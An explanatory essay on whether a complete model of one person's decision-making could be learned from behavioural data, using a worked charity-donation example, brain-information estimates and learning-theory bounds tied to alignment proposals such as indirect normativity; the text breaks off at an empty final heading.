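# Learning a complete model of human decision-making from behavioural data, and how much data would justify trusting it

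## What a complete model of human decision-making would be

A complete model of human decision-making is a rule, in practice a computer program, that gives the probability of each thing a person might do in any situation they could face. Economists, psychologists and firms have long built partial versions, which forecast what people buy, how they vote or which of two gambles they take. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, have proposed a far more ambitious version that could stand in for a particular person on questions that person was never asked. Whether this is feasible depends on whether records of behaviour contain enough information to build the model, and whether someone can say how many records would justify relying on it.

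Suppose Ruth, a pharmacist, has answered forty appeals from the same charity. Each form asked her to choose between a local food bank and a clinic abroad, and she chose the food bank 36 times and the clinic 4 times. Someone then asks the model which of the two she would choose if an aunt left her two million pounds and she had to give all of it to one of them by Friday. Ruth has never faced this choice.

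Ruth's *policy* is the full rule that gives the probability of each thing she might do, for every situation and every history leading up to it. It gives probabilities because Ruth would not always answer the same question the same way. It depends on history because forty earlier gifts, or a quarrel with the food bank's manager, might change her next one. A *behavioural model* approximates the policy and is judged only by how well it predicts her choices. A *process model* is also meant to reproduce the steps by which Ruth reaches her choice. Her *preferences* are what she wants, whether or not her choices serve it well.

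Suppose one program weighs how badly each charity needs the money against how close it is to home, and gives the food bank a 90% chance of being chosen. A second program ticks the top box 90% of the time. The food bank happened to be at the top of all forty forms, so the two programs fit the record equally well. If the clinic is at the top instead, the first program still gives the food bank 90%, while the second gives it 10%. The inheritance involves no form, and the second program might send two million pounds to whichever charity the solicitor mentions first.

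A third program looks up its answer in an enormous table that holds the first program's output for every possible situation. The first and third programs have the same policy, so they are equivalent as behavioural models. At most one of them is right as a process model, because the first weighs need against distance and the third does not.

Even the correct policy doesn't determine what Ruth prefers. She may care most about her neighbours and act on that, or she may care equally about everyone but persistently underestimate what a pound buys abroad. In the second case the mistake is in her *planner*, the rule, rational or not, that turns her preferences into behaviour. Someone who wanted to spend the inheritance according to Ruth's preferences might send it to a different place in each case. Inferring preferences from choices is a separate and hard problem.

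### Measuring the distance from the policy

To say how good a behavioural model is, one needs a unit. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If a model gave probability q to what the person then did, its *log loss* on that decision is −log₂ q bits: 1 bit if q was a half, 2 bits if q was a quarter, and nothing if the model was certain and right. *Excess loss* is how much more a model loses, on average per decision, than the true policy would. If Ruth's true probability of ticking the food bank is p and the model gives q, the excess is p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)). With p at 0.9 the figures come out like this:

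| Probability the model gives the food bank | Average log loss (bits) | Excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 0.70 | 0.637 | 0.168 |
| 0.90 (the true policy) | 0.469 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.677 | 0.208 |

Even the true policy has an average loss of almost half a bit per choice, because Ruth is a little unpredictable and no model can change that. The model at 0.99 correctly identifies her more likely choice, but it is so overconfident that its loss is higher than that of the underconfident model at 0.70. A model that gave the food bank probability 1 would incur an infinite loss the first time Ruth ticked the other box.

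Losses add up over decisions. A loss of 0.168 bits per appeal totals 6.7 bits over forty appeals, which corresponds to odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of the true policy over the model at 0.70.

A model of people on average is different from a model of one person. Imagine a thousand donors, half of whom always choose the food bank and half of whom always choose the clinic. A model that gives every donor a 50% chance of choosing either one matches the population exactly but loses one bit on every decision, while a model of each individual would lose nothing. If the population model also takes each donor's earlier choices as input, it loses one bit on the first appeal and nothing afterwards, because one choice is enough to predict the rest. Real donors are less consistent, so a single choice would reveal less about them.

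A complete model must also be accurate in unusual situations. Suppose a model matches Ruth exactly in 9,999 of every 10,000 situations she meets, but in the remaining one gives a probability of 1% to something she is certain to do. Its excess loss is 6.6 bits in that situation, but less than a thousandth of a bit on average. The average depends on which situations it covers, and an average over Ruth's ordinary weeks gives almost no weight to inheriting two million pounds. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations on which people trained and tested a model and those in which they use it.

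### Description length and simplicity

Nobody could store a complete policy as a list of answers. A conversation of 300 yes-or-no questions has 2^300 possible histories of answers, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any usable model has to be a program far shorter than the full list.

The *description length* of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A sequence of a million alternating zeros and ones has a tiny K because one line of code can print it. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a K of about a million, because no program does much better than listing the tosses. The K of a policy is the length of the shortest program that takes in a situation and a history and outputs the right probabilities. Changing the programming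 language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two languages, though that number can be large in practice. A more serious limitation is that no general procedure can compute K, although it can still be used in definitions.

A learner also needs a *prior*, the weight it gives each hypothesis before it sees any data. A *simplicity prior* gives short programs more weight. In the standard version, which goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Program length and log loss on the record can then be added together, since both are measured in bits, and the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total.

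This can go wrong in Ruth's case. Suppose the top-box program is 20 bits shorter than the one that weighs need against distance. The prior then makes it about a million times more probable. The forty forms don't change those odds, and forty thousand more like them wouldn't either, because both programs give the same probability to every tick. Forms with the clinic at the top would change the odds. If Ruth does weigh need against distance, each such form would move the odds by about 2.5 bits on average towards the program that does the same, so about eight of them would cancel the prior's advantage.

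### Why alignment researchers want such a model

Nobody has written down what people value precisely enough to give it to a powerful AI system as its goal. One response is to describe the values indirectly instead of listing them. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic entry *indirect normativity* uses the term for approaches that specify an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. If that agent is a human, someone has to supply a model of that human.

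The need also arises in a more modest scheme, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called approval-directed behaviour. *Superintelligence 21*, part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reproduces its core. An agent named Arthur estimates how highly a human named Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh never considers most of these actions, so Arthur's estimates are a behavioural model of how Hugh would answer questions nobody has asked him. Arthur is also limited by Hugh's judgement, so at chess he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even though Hugh may be wrong.

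Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, relied much more heavily on the model. To his knowledge, the result was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not regard it as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The proposal first defines a person as the simplest program that could have produced a detailed set of data collected on one real human. Accounts of the proposal describe the data differently. *Superintelligence 21* refers to high-resolution data about a real human, while a reply in the discussion thread *What is paul-boxing?*, evidently by Christiano, describes the model as the simplest one consistent with observed input and output. The difference matters because high-resolution data could include recordings from inside the brain,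 which contain more information than a list of choices. In either case, the program only has to be the simplest one that fits the data, so the proposal differs from whole brain emulation, which simulates a particular brain from a scan of its structure.

The second step puts the modelled person in an idealised environment, also a mathematical object, that contains a computer with unlimited power and memory. The person can use the computer to think for as long as they like, run experiments, make copies of themselves, and build a pleasant place to live and a community to work with. Their task is to work out what should be done.

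In the last step, the AI takes as its own goal the values that the modelled person finally settles on. It does not have to run the whole process first, which would be impossible. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay critical of the proposal, compares this definition of the AI's goal to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly. The AI would have to reason about the result as a mathematician reasons about such a number. For example, it might be confident that the person would not end up endorsing torture long before it knew anything else about their conclusions.

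A definition can specify a person's values without giving an AI a practical way to learn them. An early objection illustrates this by replacing the recorded data with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. A search through all possible data would still find the right record, so the definition still singles out the same person and the same final values. But an AI with realistic computing power could learn nothing about the person from the hash. The natural reply is that a real AI could also study the people around it or ask them. That seems right, but the AI would then be relying on ordinary learning about people, which the formal definition had appeared to make unnecessary.

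Christiano later moved away from part of this. The reply in *What is paul-boxing?* distinguishes the 2012 post's boxed model of a person, which it calls mostly superseded, from the plan of extrapolating values by seeing what someone would do in a favourable environment, which it calls probably more important. It also advises against specifying values through a definition of a human mind, and prefers an instruction closer to "do whatever it is that people want", with the AI asking people when the time comes. An AI that can ask people what they want needs a much weaker model of them. The older idea has still had successors. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, worked out the mathematics of a plan called QACI, in which an idealised reasoner with a simplicity prior must infer how a person would have answered a different question from the one they received.

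### Why this asks more than predicting purchases

A retailer can be wrong about many customers and still order the right stock, because errors about different people partly cancel and the retailer can spot the rest in next month's sales. A survey firm is in much the same position. Christiano's proposal models one person and produces one final output, so errors can't cancel across people, and there is no later behaviour from the real person to check the output against.

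The situation is also unlike any on record, because nobody has spent centuries thinking with access to an unlimited computer. A person in that situation would soon work out that their world was hypothetical, and might well change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter, which purchase histories would not help predict.

The longer a model runs, the more likely it is to depart from what the real person would do. Suppose it has a 1% chance, at each step, of doing something the person would not have done. That is excellent for a single purchase, but the chance of getting through a hundred steps without a departure is about 37%, and through a thousand about 1 in 23,000. Many departures would be harmless, and the real person, given two runs, would not take the same path twice, so it matters more whether different paths lead to the same place. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*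 considers the hopeful possibility that the right values stand out so clearly that almost any mind finds them given enough time, but judges it too uncertain to stake the future on. If the paths do diverge, a powerful AI makes the problem worse, because pursuing a slightly wrong goal very hard can lead to results quite unlike those of the right one.

The same essay argues that modelling decisions turn into moral ones. For example, people are less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but knowing what hunger is like is part of why people sympathise with others, which is a reason to keep it in. This objection to the first step of the proposal is weaker than it looks, because nobody chooses the parts of the model by hand. The simplest program that fits the data will include hunger if hunger is needed to fit them. The objection has more force against the second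 step, where somebody must decide whether the person in the idealised setting gets hungry, what company they have and how long they think. The final values could depend on each of these choices.

Strictly, the proposal needs only the policy. Nobody has to infer Ruth's preferences from her donations, because the model would output its conclusions at the end, and a lookup table with the right entries would serve as well as a faithful copy of her reasoning. But the policy has to be right in cases where nobody can check it, and in practice the best reason to trust the model there would be evidence that its decision process works like hers.

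A small error in a simulated brain could ruin its behaviour, but *What is paul-boxing?* argues that this makes a person easier to model rather than harder, because observation quickly rules out models that predict badly. This is a good argument, but only about errors that affect behaviour in situations someone has observed. For example, the top-box model of Ruth was badly wrong, but the error didn't show in forty forms in a row.

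## How much information a brain holds and how fast behaviour reveals it

The amount of observation needed to learn a person's policy depends partly on how complicated the policy is, and the brain that produces it seems a natural place to look for a limit on that complexity. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. More recent figures are even further apart, mainly because they measure different things.

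### Genes, synapses and memories

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it takes 2 bits to record. The whole sequence therefore takes 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.78 gigabytes (a byte is 8 bits). Most of the sequence is the same in everyone. According to the essay *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge*, the difference between one person's genome and a reference genome fits into about 4 megabytes.

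Neuroscientists generally think the brain stores memories in the strengths of its synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. There are so many synapses that an estimate based on them is vastly larger. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured how precisely the brain sets these strengths. They used an electron microscope to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. The block was a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and in it they looked for places where one nerve fibre formed two synapses with the same branch of a receiving neuron. Both synapses had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size would show how imprecisely the brain sets their strengths.

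The paired contacts were almost identical in size, typically varying by about 8%, while sizes across the whole block varied by a factor of 60. An observer could therefore reliably tell apart about 26 sizes, which amounts to log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, per synapse. Bartol and colleagues present this as a minimum, since the brain may set strengths more precisely than the pairs reveal. The sample was fewer than two dozen pairs, all from rats, so the decimal place is unreliable, but this hardly matters because the number of synapses is much less certain. *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* gives a range of 10^14 to 10^15 for the human brain. At the lower count, 4.7 bits per synapse gives 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or 59 terabytes.

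Zheng and Meister (2024) do nearly the same calculation in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and round the result to 50 terabytes. They call this a vast overestimate because it assumes that every combination of synaptic strengths would make a working brain. But the figure is also too low in one respect, because it leaves out which neurons each synapse connects. Sandberg and Bostrom's storage table for whole brain emulation, reproduced in the online essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences*, allows 8 bytes for each of 10^15 connections, or 8,000 terabytes in total, with 4 of those bytes recording where the connection goes.

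There is also some doubt about whether synapses hold long-term memories at all. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) reviews evidence against it, including that the hippocampus replaces most of its dendritic spines, the small outgrowths that carry many of its synapses, every two weeks. Cook suggests that the machinery of gene activity stores memories instead. He acknowledges that this is speculative, but if he is even partly right, the synapse count measures the capacity of the wrong component.

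Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember*, used performance on memory tests, rather than the brain's hardware, to estimate how much information people retain. He estimated that concentrated reading added about 1.2 bits per second to long-term memory and looking at pictures added 2.3. He took central values of 2 bits gained per second and one billionth of the stored total lost per second. At those rates, losses cancel gains once the total reaches 2 billion bits, and the net gain over 70 years is 1.4 billion bits. His various methods all gave around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

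The smallest estimate covers only language. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how much uncertainty a learner must resolve for each part of a language. Nearly all of the total comes from the meanings of words. The paper treats a meaning as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions. Locating that region takes about 1 bit per dimension, so 40,000 words require 12 million bits. The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits, a rough sense of how common each word is adds 80,000, and the whole of syntax adds only about 700. The best guess for the total is 12.5 million bits, with a lower bound of 0.8 million and an upper bound of 41 million. The estimate omits several things that are hard to count, including which words tend to follow which and how particular acquaintances talk.

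| Estimate | Method | What it counts | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses, from Bartol and colleagues | 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each | Strengths the synapses could take | 4.7 × 10^14 | 59 TB |
| Genome | 3.1 billion base pairs at 2 bits each | The DNA sequence for the whole body | 6.2 × 10^9 | 0.78 GB |
| Memory, from Landauer | Memory tests, extended over a lifetime | What people can show they remember | about 10^9 | about 125 MB |
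| Language, from Mollica and Piantadosi | Uncertainty that a learner removes | Knowledge of English | 1.25 × 10^7 | 1.56 MB |

The largest of these figures is nearly 40 million times the smallest. Some of the gap is due to scope, since English is only part of what people remember, but most of it comes from confusing how much a system can store, how much it does store, and the length of the shortest description of what it stores. For example, a disk with a capacity of one terabyte might hold 100,000 copies of the same 3-megabyte photograph. The files occupy 300 gigabytes, but a description of them only has to include the photograph once and give the number of copies. If the disk controls a door that opens only when the photograph shows a cat, the door's behaviour depends on just one bit of information about the files.

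The synapse figure is an estimate of capacity. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory* points out that having many synapses doesn't imply that they all contribute to memory. Even a synapse that does contribute may hold less than its size suggests, because a network of neurons may not be able to store and retrieve everything an ideal observer could read off the synapse under a microscope, a distinction that *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* draws. By contrast, Landauer described his figure as an estimate of "how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities" in a reply to a critic, which Mollica and Piantadosi cite.

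A complete model of Ruth needs the information that affects what she does, like the bit that controls the door. The amount of that information is the description length of her policy, which no row of the table measures. Landauer's tests would detect the drug names she knows but not how impatient she gets with a long queue. The synapse count includes many differences that would never change what she does.

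### The fertilised egg and everything since

An argument from development gives a much tighter limit than counting synapses. A brain grows from a fertilised egg according to physical laws that are the same for everybody, and it receives input from outside as it develops. A program that simulated this process, given the contents of the egg and a record of the input, would reproduce the brain. So the brain's description length can't exceed the length of the simulator plus the bits in the egg plus the bits in the input. Growth produces an enormous amount of structure without adding to this total. The simulation might take impractically long to run, but the limit would still hold because description length doesn't depend on running time.

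Zheng and Meister make generous estimates of the information a brain could get from the genome and from experience. They count about 6 billion bits for the genome, as if every base controlled a separate feature of the brain. For experience, they assume a person absorbs 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years, which makes about 3 × 10^10 bits, or a little under 4 gigabytes. The total is about 5 gigabytes, roughly a ten-thousandth of their synapse-based estimate.

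*Is your brain more complicated than your fridge* puts the total below 300 megabytes. It counts 75 to 115 megabytes for the 10 to 15% of the genome that it estimates is functional, and 150 megabytes for the language an American child overhears before the age of ten. It assumes that what adults say contains most of what a child learns by looking at things and handling them, on the grounds that people who can't see still develop normal intelligence. But blind children still learn by touch, and nobody has shown that conversation contains what they learn that way.

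In both versions, the result depends almost entirely on how much of the input is counted. Zheng and Meister calculate that the colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Even at one billion bits per second, 70 years of waking life would bring in about 1.5 × 10^18 bits, roughly three thousand times the synapse figure, and the argument would give no useful limit. The 5-gigabyte limit therefore holds only if the brain retains almost nothing of what reaches the senses.

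There is decent evidence that people take information into conscious memory slowly. Even contestants in memory competitions, who train to take in as much as they can, manage between 5 and 18 bits per second. Landauer's estimate is 2 bits per second, and Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of the total language information a person learns works out at about 1,900 bits a day over 18 years.

Learning without awareness is the weak point of the argument. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges only within about 20 degrees of vertical, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed to some extent. The new statistics differ only in that edges cover a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, to describe. Zheng and Meister add that natural scenes have much the same statistics in every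 part of the visual field, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each part. This answer works well for edges but much less well for faces or riding a bicycle, where what people learn isn't a single statistic repeated across the visual field.

The deep learning researcher Geoffrey Hinton has drawn almost the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. In a remark that *How Complex Are Individual Differences* quotes, he notes that a person has about 10^14 synapses but lives for only about 10^9 seconds, and argues that the brain must learn a great deal from raw perception, because nothing else could supply 10^5 constraints per second. If each constraint added one incompressible bit, the input would total about 10^14 bits, which would bring the limit back near the synapse figure. Hinton's argument assumes that the synapses need that many constraints, though, whereas Zheng and Meister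 think that most of the capacity is spare. Neither side has measured how much a brain learns from a lifetime of perception. *How Complex Are Individual Differences* points out that people live in similar perceptual worlds, so what they learn from perception is probably much the same. That learning would then add far more to a description of human beings in general than to a description of how Ruth differs from other people.

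Chance is a further difficulty, because the egg and the input don't fully determine the brain. The same essay cites a review of twin studies covering thousands of traits, in which genes accounted for about half of the variation between people and shared family environment for 17%. The remaining third includes measurement error and experiences that only one twin had, but some of it is presumably luck in how each brain grew. A full description of one brain would have to include the result of every such accident. A description of the policy needs to include only the effects of accidents that change behaviour, such as the ones that left Ruth bolder than her sister.

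The 300-megabyte version leaves these out on purpose. It excludes randomness and "character traits" that could have been different without changing basic mental functioning. It therefore describes a working human mind, but without the character traits that someone modelling Ruth wants to know. Those traits may not take much space. *How Complex Are Individual Differences* estimates that a kilobyte could hold a large number of test scores and demographic facts that together predict a lot about a person. That would still be some way short of a complete policy, and nobody knows how many more bits the rest would take.

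### Ten bits per second

Human behaviour conveys information slowly, at about 10 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's estimate. Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters per second. Each character carries only about 1 bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess the next letter, so the total is about 10 bits per second. Typists evidently rely on this predictability, since they slow down sharply when copying random letters. In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, Meister reasoned that a typist could produce about a thousand different strings of letters in the next second, which also gives about 10 bits, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

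Other tasks give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so a record-holder who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Another champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits over five minutes corresponds to 4.9 bits per second, and professional players of the computer game StarCraft reach about 10. Slow fingers don't seem to explain these low rates, because speedcubers spend about as long looking at the cube as they do turning it.

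Rates vary a fair amount around the average. In Zheng and Meister's list, they range from about 5 bits per second for experiments in which people respond to one of several signals to 30–50 for recognising objects. Speech is at 39, three times the 13 for following a talk in English. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) calls the figure of 10 contested and puts the serial stage of human cognition at tens of bits per second. A factor of three or four is small compared with the disagreements about the brain itself, but it is a reason not to treat 10 as a fixed value.

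Other critics object to what the estimate leaves out. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates. Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high rates, calculates that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits per second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10), based on 14 major groups of joints, 10 positions for each group, and 10 samples a second.

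This sum treats every joint as independent of the others and every sample as independent of the last. But walking moves the hips and knees together, and a knee that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent. The true figure for posture must therefore be well below 465, though it could still be above 10.

The more serious issue is that someone has to decide which differences count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the rate includes only differences that change the outcome of a given task. Pressing another key changes the text, but pressing the same key a little harder does not, so Zheng and Meister treat the force of a keystroke as noise. That is reasonable if the task is typing. But the policy covers everything a person might do, and a detail that doesn't affect the task can still reveal something about the person. If Ruth's pen hovers over the clinic's box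 before she ticks the food bank, the completed form is the same, but an observer has learned that the choice was close. Recording hesitations, tone of voice and facial expressions would yield more than 10 bits per second, and recordings from inside the brain could add more. Nobody appears to have worked out how much of this extra information would help predict decisions.

### A lifetime of behaviour

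Seventy years at 16 waking hours a day is about 1.47 billion seconds. At 10 bits per second, everything a person does in a lifetime comes to 1.5 × 10^10 bits, or 1.8 gigabytes. This is of the same order as Zheng and Meister's limit for the egg and the input, which matters for any argument about how much data a learner would need. It is also far more than anybody produces. Many of the rates come from record-holders and other experts performing at their limits, and Zheng and Meister say that people need 10 bits per second only in worst-case situations.

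Written text falls far short of it. *How Complex Are Individual Differences* describes a person who types 100 words a minute throughout the waking hours of an 80-year life. This person would write 2.8 billion words, which the essay puts at 22.4 gigabytes. (It converts this to 0.22 terabytes, but it should be 0.022.) The text contains less information than its file size suggests, again because English is predictable. At five characters a word and 1 bit per character, it contains 1.4 × 10^10 bits. This is close to the total for a waking lifetime because the typing speed is close to Zheng and Meister's.

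Real people write much less. If Ruth writes 1,000 words a day in emails and messages for 60 years, she will write 22 million words, containing about 110 million bits, or 14 megabytes. That is less than 1% of the lifetime figure. Her forty charity forms contain about 19 bits in all, the amount an expert typist produces in two seconds.

All of these rates overstate how fast behaviour reveals a person, because many of the bits come from somewhere else. The copy typist's keystrokes come almost entirely from the manuscript, so an observer who had it could predict nearly all of them. The observer would still learn how fast she types and which words she tends to misspell. The speedcuber's 65 bits come from whoever scrambled the cube. More of Ruth's email comes from Ruth, but some of it comes from the message she is answering.

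Ruth's own unpredictability also accounts for part of the rate. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that she chooses the food bank 90% or 50% of the time. The observer then expects the food bank with 70% probability, so Ruth's next tick carries 0.88 bits on average. If the observer already knew which figure was right, the tick would still carry an average of 0.73 bits. Only the difference, about 0.15 bits, is information about her policy. Once the observer is sure that the figure is 90%, each new form will still carry 0.47 bits on average but will reveal nothing more about how she chooses between those two boxes.

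## The argument that brain complexity bounds the data needed

A person's brain holds a limited amount of information, so a limited amount of behaviour ought to be enough to learn how that person decides. Parts of this argument appear in several places in the alignment literature, but nobody there seems to have written it out in full. The version below is a reconstruction, in which K is the description length of Ruth's policy in bits.

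1. The information in Ruth's brain, senses and muscles is enough to write a program that reproduces her policy, so K is finite and no larger than that program.
2. A learner with a simplicity prior gives the true policy a weight of at least 2^−K before it sees any data.
3. Such a learner's total log loss never exceeds the true policy's by more than K bits, however many decisions it predicts.
4. Its average excess loss over n decisions is therefore at most K/n bits, which becomes as small as anyone likes when n is large enough.
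5. Somebody can record that many of Ruth's decisions.

The limit of K bits on the total is a theorem, given the prior. The theorem doesn't settle whether a real learner can use such a prior or whether anybody can record enough decisions.

The claim that K is finite rests on the argument from development, that the egg and a lifetime's input are enough to specify a brain. *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* uses part of this argument, treating genome size as an upper limit on the complexity of the learning algorithm people are born with.

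*Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post, comes closest to the argument as a whole. It proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and recording what they type. A learner then picks the most probable policy from a set that includes the true one, and its operators freeze that policy once they are satisfied. The post suggests that the frozen policy would be safe to run if enough rounds were recorded, but it doesn't estimate how many that would take.

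*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents a learner that imitates a person and asks them for help when its candidate models disagree. The post assumes that one of the candidates is correct, on the grounds that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. In the comments, the post's author mentions the key theorem in passing: if a learner takes every candidate into account, the limit on its errors grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the true candidate's prior weight, which is K for a weight of 2^−K. Another comment puts the prior weight of the correct model of a human at probably less than 2^−(10^14) and presents this as a difficulty for the proposal. The exponent matches the lower estimate of the number of synapses, but the comment gives no source for it.

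### Why the total cannot exceed K

The simplest case is a person who always gives the same answer in the same situation. The learner starts with a list of candidate programs whose weights add up to at most 1. It predicts whatever the candidates with most of the remaining weight predict. When a prediction is wrong, the learner deletes the candidates that made it, which held at least half of the remaining weight. After m mistakes, the remaining weight is at most 2^−m. The true program has weight at least 2^−K and is never deleted, because it is never wrong, so m is at most K. If K is a billion, the learner makes at most a billion mistakes, even over trillions of decisions.

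Ruth does vary, so a model of her has to give probabilities. The learner gives the whole record a weighted average of the probabilities that the candidates give it:

M(record) = w₁P₁(record) + w₂P₂(record) + …

Here P₁ is the probability of the record according to the first candidate, w₁ is that candidate's prior weight, and so on. One of the terms belongs to Ruth's true policy, and none of the others is negative. If P is the probability of the record under her true policy, it follows that

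M(record) ≥ 2^−K × P(record).

Taking −log₂ of both sides turns the probabilities into log losses, so the learner's total loss is at most the true policy's total loss plus K. Dividing by n shows that the learner's average loss exceeds the true policy's by at most K/n.

This derivation doesn't depend on where the situations come from. They can arrive in any order, and an opponent could even choose them to make the learner do badly.

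No general theorem can replace K with a smaller number. Suppose Ruth tossed a coin in childhood for each of a billion yes-or-no questions and has stuck to the results ever since. Her policy is a list of a billion random answers. Any learner that starts with no information about the tosses will lose one bit on average the first time each question comes up, for a total of a billion bits once every question has come up.

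*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) proves a related result for a learner that acts as well as observes. The total divergence between its actions and those of any computable target is finite, so large departures happen only finitely often. The learner never treats its own actions as evidence, which prevents false updates. Suppose a model gives equal probability to Ruth choosing the food bank 90% of the time and 50% of the time, and it chooses the clinic on her behalf. If it updated as though Ruth had made that choice, the probability of the 50% hypothesis would rise from a half to five sixths, even though the choice gave no information about Ruth.

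### The version for a fixed list of candidates

Machine learning textbooks usually give a different bound. It applies to a list of 2^K candidates, each giving one definite answer in every situation. It assumes that one candidate is always right and that the situations come independently from a fixed source. The learner picks any candidate that fits all n recorded decisions.

Let ε be the highest error rate that the user will accept, so that ε = 0.01 means one wrong answer in a hundred. A candidate with an error rate above ε gets any one recorded decision right with probability less than 1 − ε, and gets all n right with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most 2^K such candidates, so the chance that even one of them survives is less than 2^K × e^(−εn). Let δ be the largest chance of this failure that the user will accept. Setting the product to δ or less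 and solving for n gives

n ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693.

High confidence requires almost no extra data. When K is a billion, K ln 2 is 693 million, and cutting the chance of failure to one in a million adds only 13.8. At an error rate of 0.01, the data needed is about 6.9 × 10^10 decisions.

This version covers new situations, provided that they come from the same source as the old ones. But it doesn't apply to Ruth as it stands, because she chooses the food bank 90% of the time, so no candidate that gives definite answers can always be right about her. When every candidate is sometimes wrong, the learner has to compare their error rates. By a standard result, estimating all of these rates to within ε takes about (K ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²) decisions. When ε is 0.01, that is fifty times as many as before.

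### Decisions and years

Suppose the target is an average excess loss of 0.01 bits per decision, which is fairly strict. A model that gave the food bank a probability of 86% when the true probability was 90% would just about meet it.

K/n falls to 0.01 when n is 100 times K. If K is 10^9, roughly Landauer's estimate of what people remember, n must be 10^11 decisions. A year of 16-hour days has about 21 million waking seconds, so at one decision every ten seconds, Ruth would need 48,000 years to make them.

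These figures are enough to guarantee the result, but a learner might need less. There is also a lower bound on the data needed, because a record of B bits can take at most 2^B forms and so can distinguish at most 2^B possibilities. If Ruth's policy contains K arbitrary bits, meaning the learner has no reason to expect one setting of them over another, then determining them all takes a record of at least K bits. At 10 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's rate for human behaviour, that takes at least K/10 seconds. If K = 10^9, that is 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years of non-stop recording.

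| K in bits | Where the figure comes from | Decisions that guarantee 0.01 bits | Years, at one decision every ten waking seconds | Least time to fix K arbitrary bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^7 | Knowledge of a language | 1.2 × 10^9 | 570 | 14 days |
| 10^9 | What people remember | 10^11 | 48,000 | 3.2 years |
| 4.7 × 10^14 | Capacity of the synapses | 4.7 × 10^16 | 22 billion | 1.5 million years |

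None of these values of K measures anybody's policy, so the table only shows how the answer depends on K.

In waking time, the three years become nearly five, which is still only a ten-thousandth of the other bound, 48,000 years. A factor of 100 comes from the accuracy demanded, since the guarantee needs 100 decisions for every bit of K. The other factor of 100 comes from recording only yes-or-no decisions. At 10 bits per second, Ruth's behaviour would supply 100 bits in the ten seconds that the other calculation allows for each decision, but a yes-or-no decision can supply at most one bit. Fixing a billion arbitrary bits from such decisions alone would therefore take at least 476 years at one decision every ten waking seconds.

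Three years is also optimistic, because only part of the information in Ruth's behaviour is about her policy. In the earlier example, that part was 0.15 of the 0.88 bits in her next tick. At that ratio, the recording would have to last nearly nineteen years.

A lifetime of behaviour amounts to about 1.5 × 10^10 bits, less than a thirty-thousandth of the synapse figure. If a model had to get at least one arbitrary bit right for every synapse, nobody could learn it by watching behaviour. But a difference between two brains that never shows in a lifetime of behaviour can't worsen a model's predictions about that lifetime. The difference could still matter in a situation that never came up, such as the inheritance.

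### How many of the bits a learner needs

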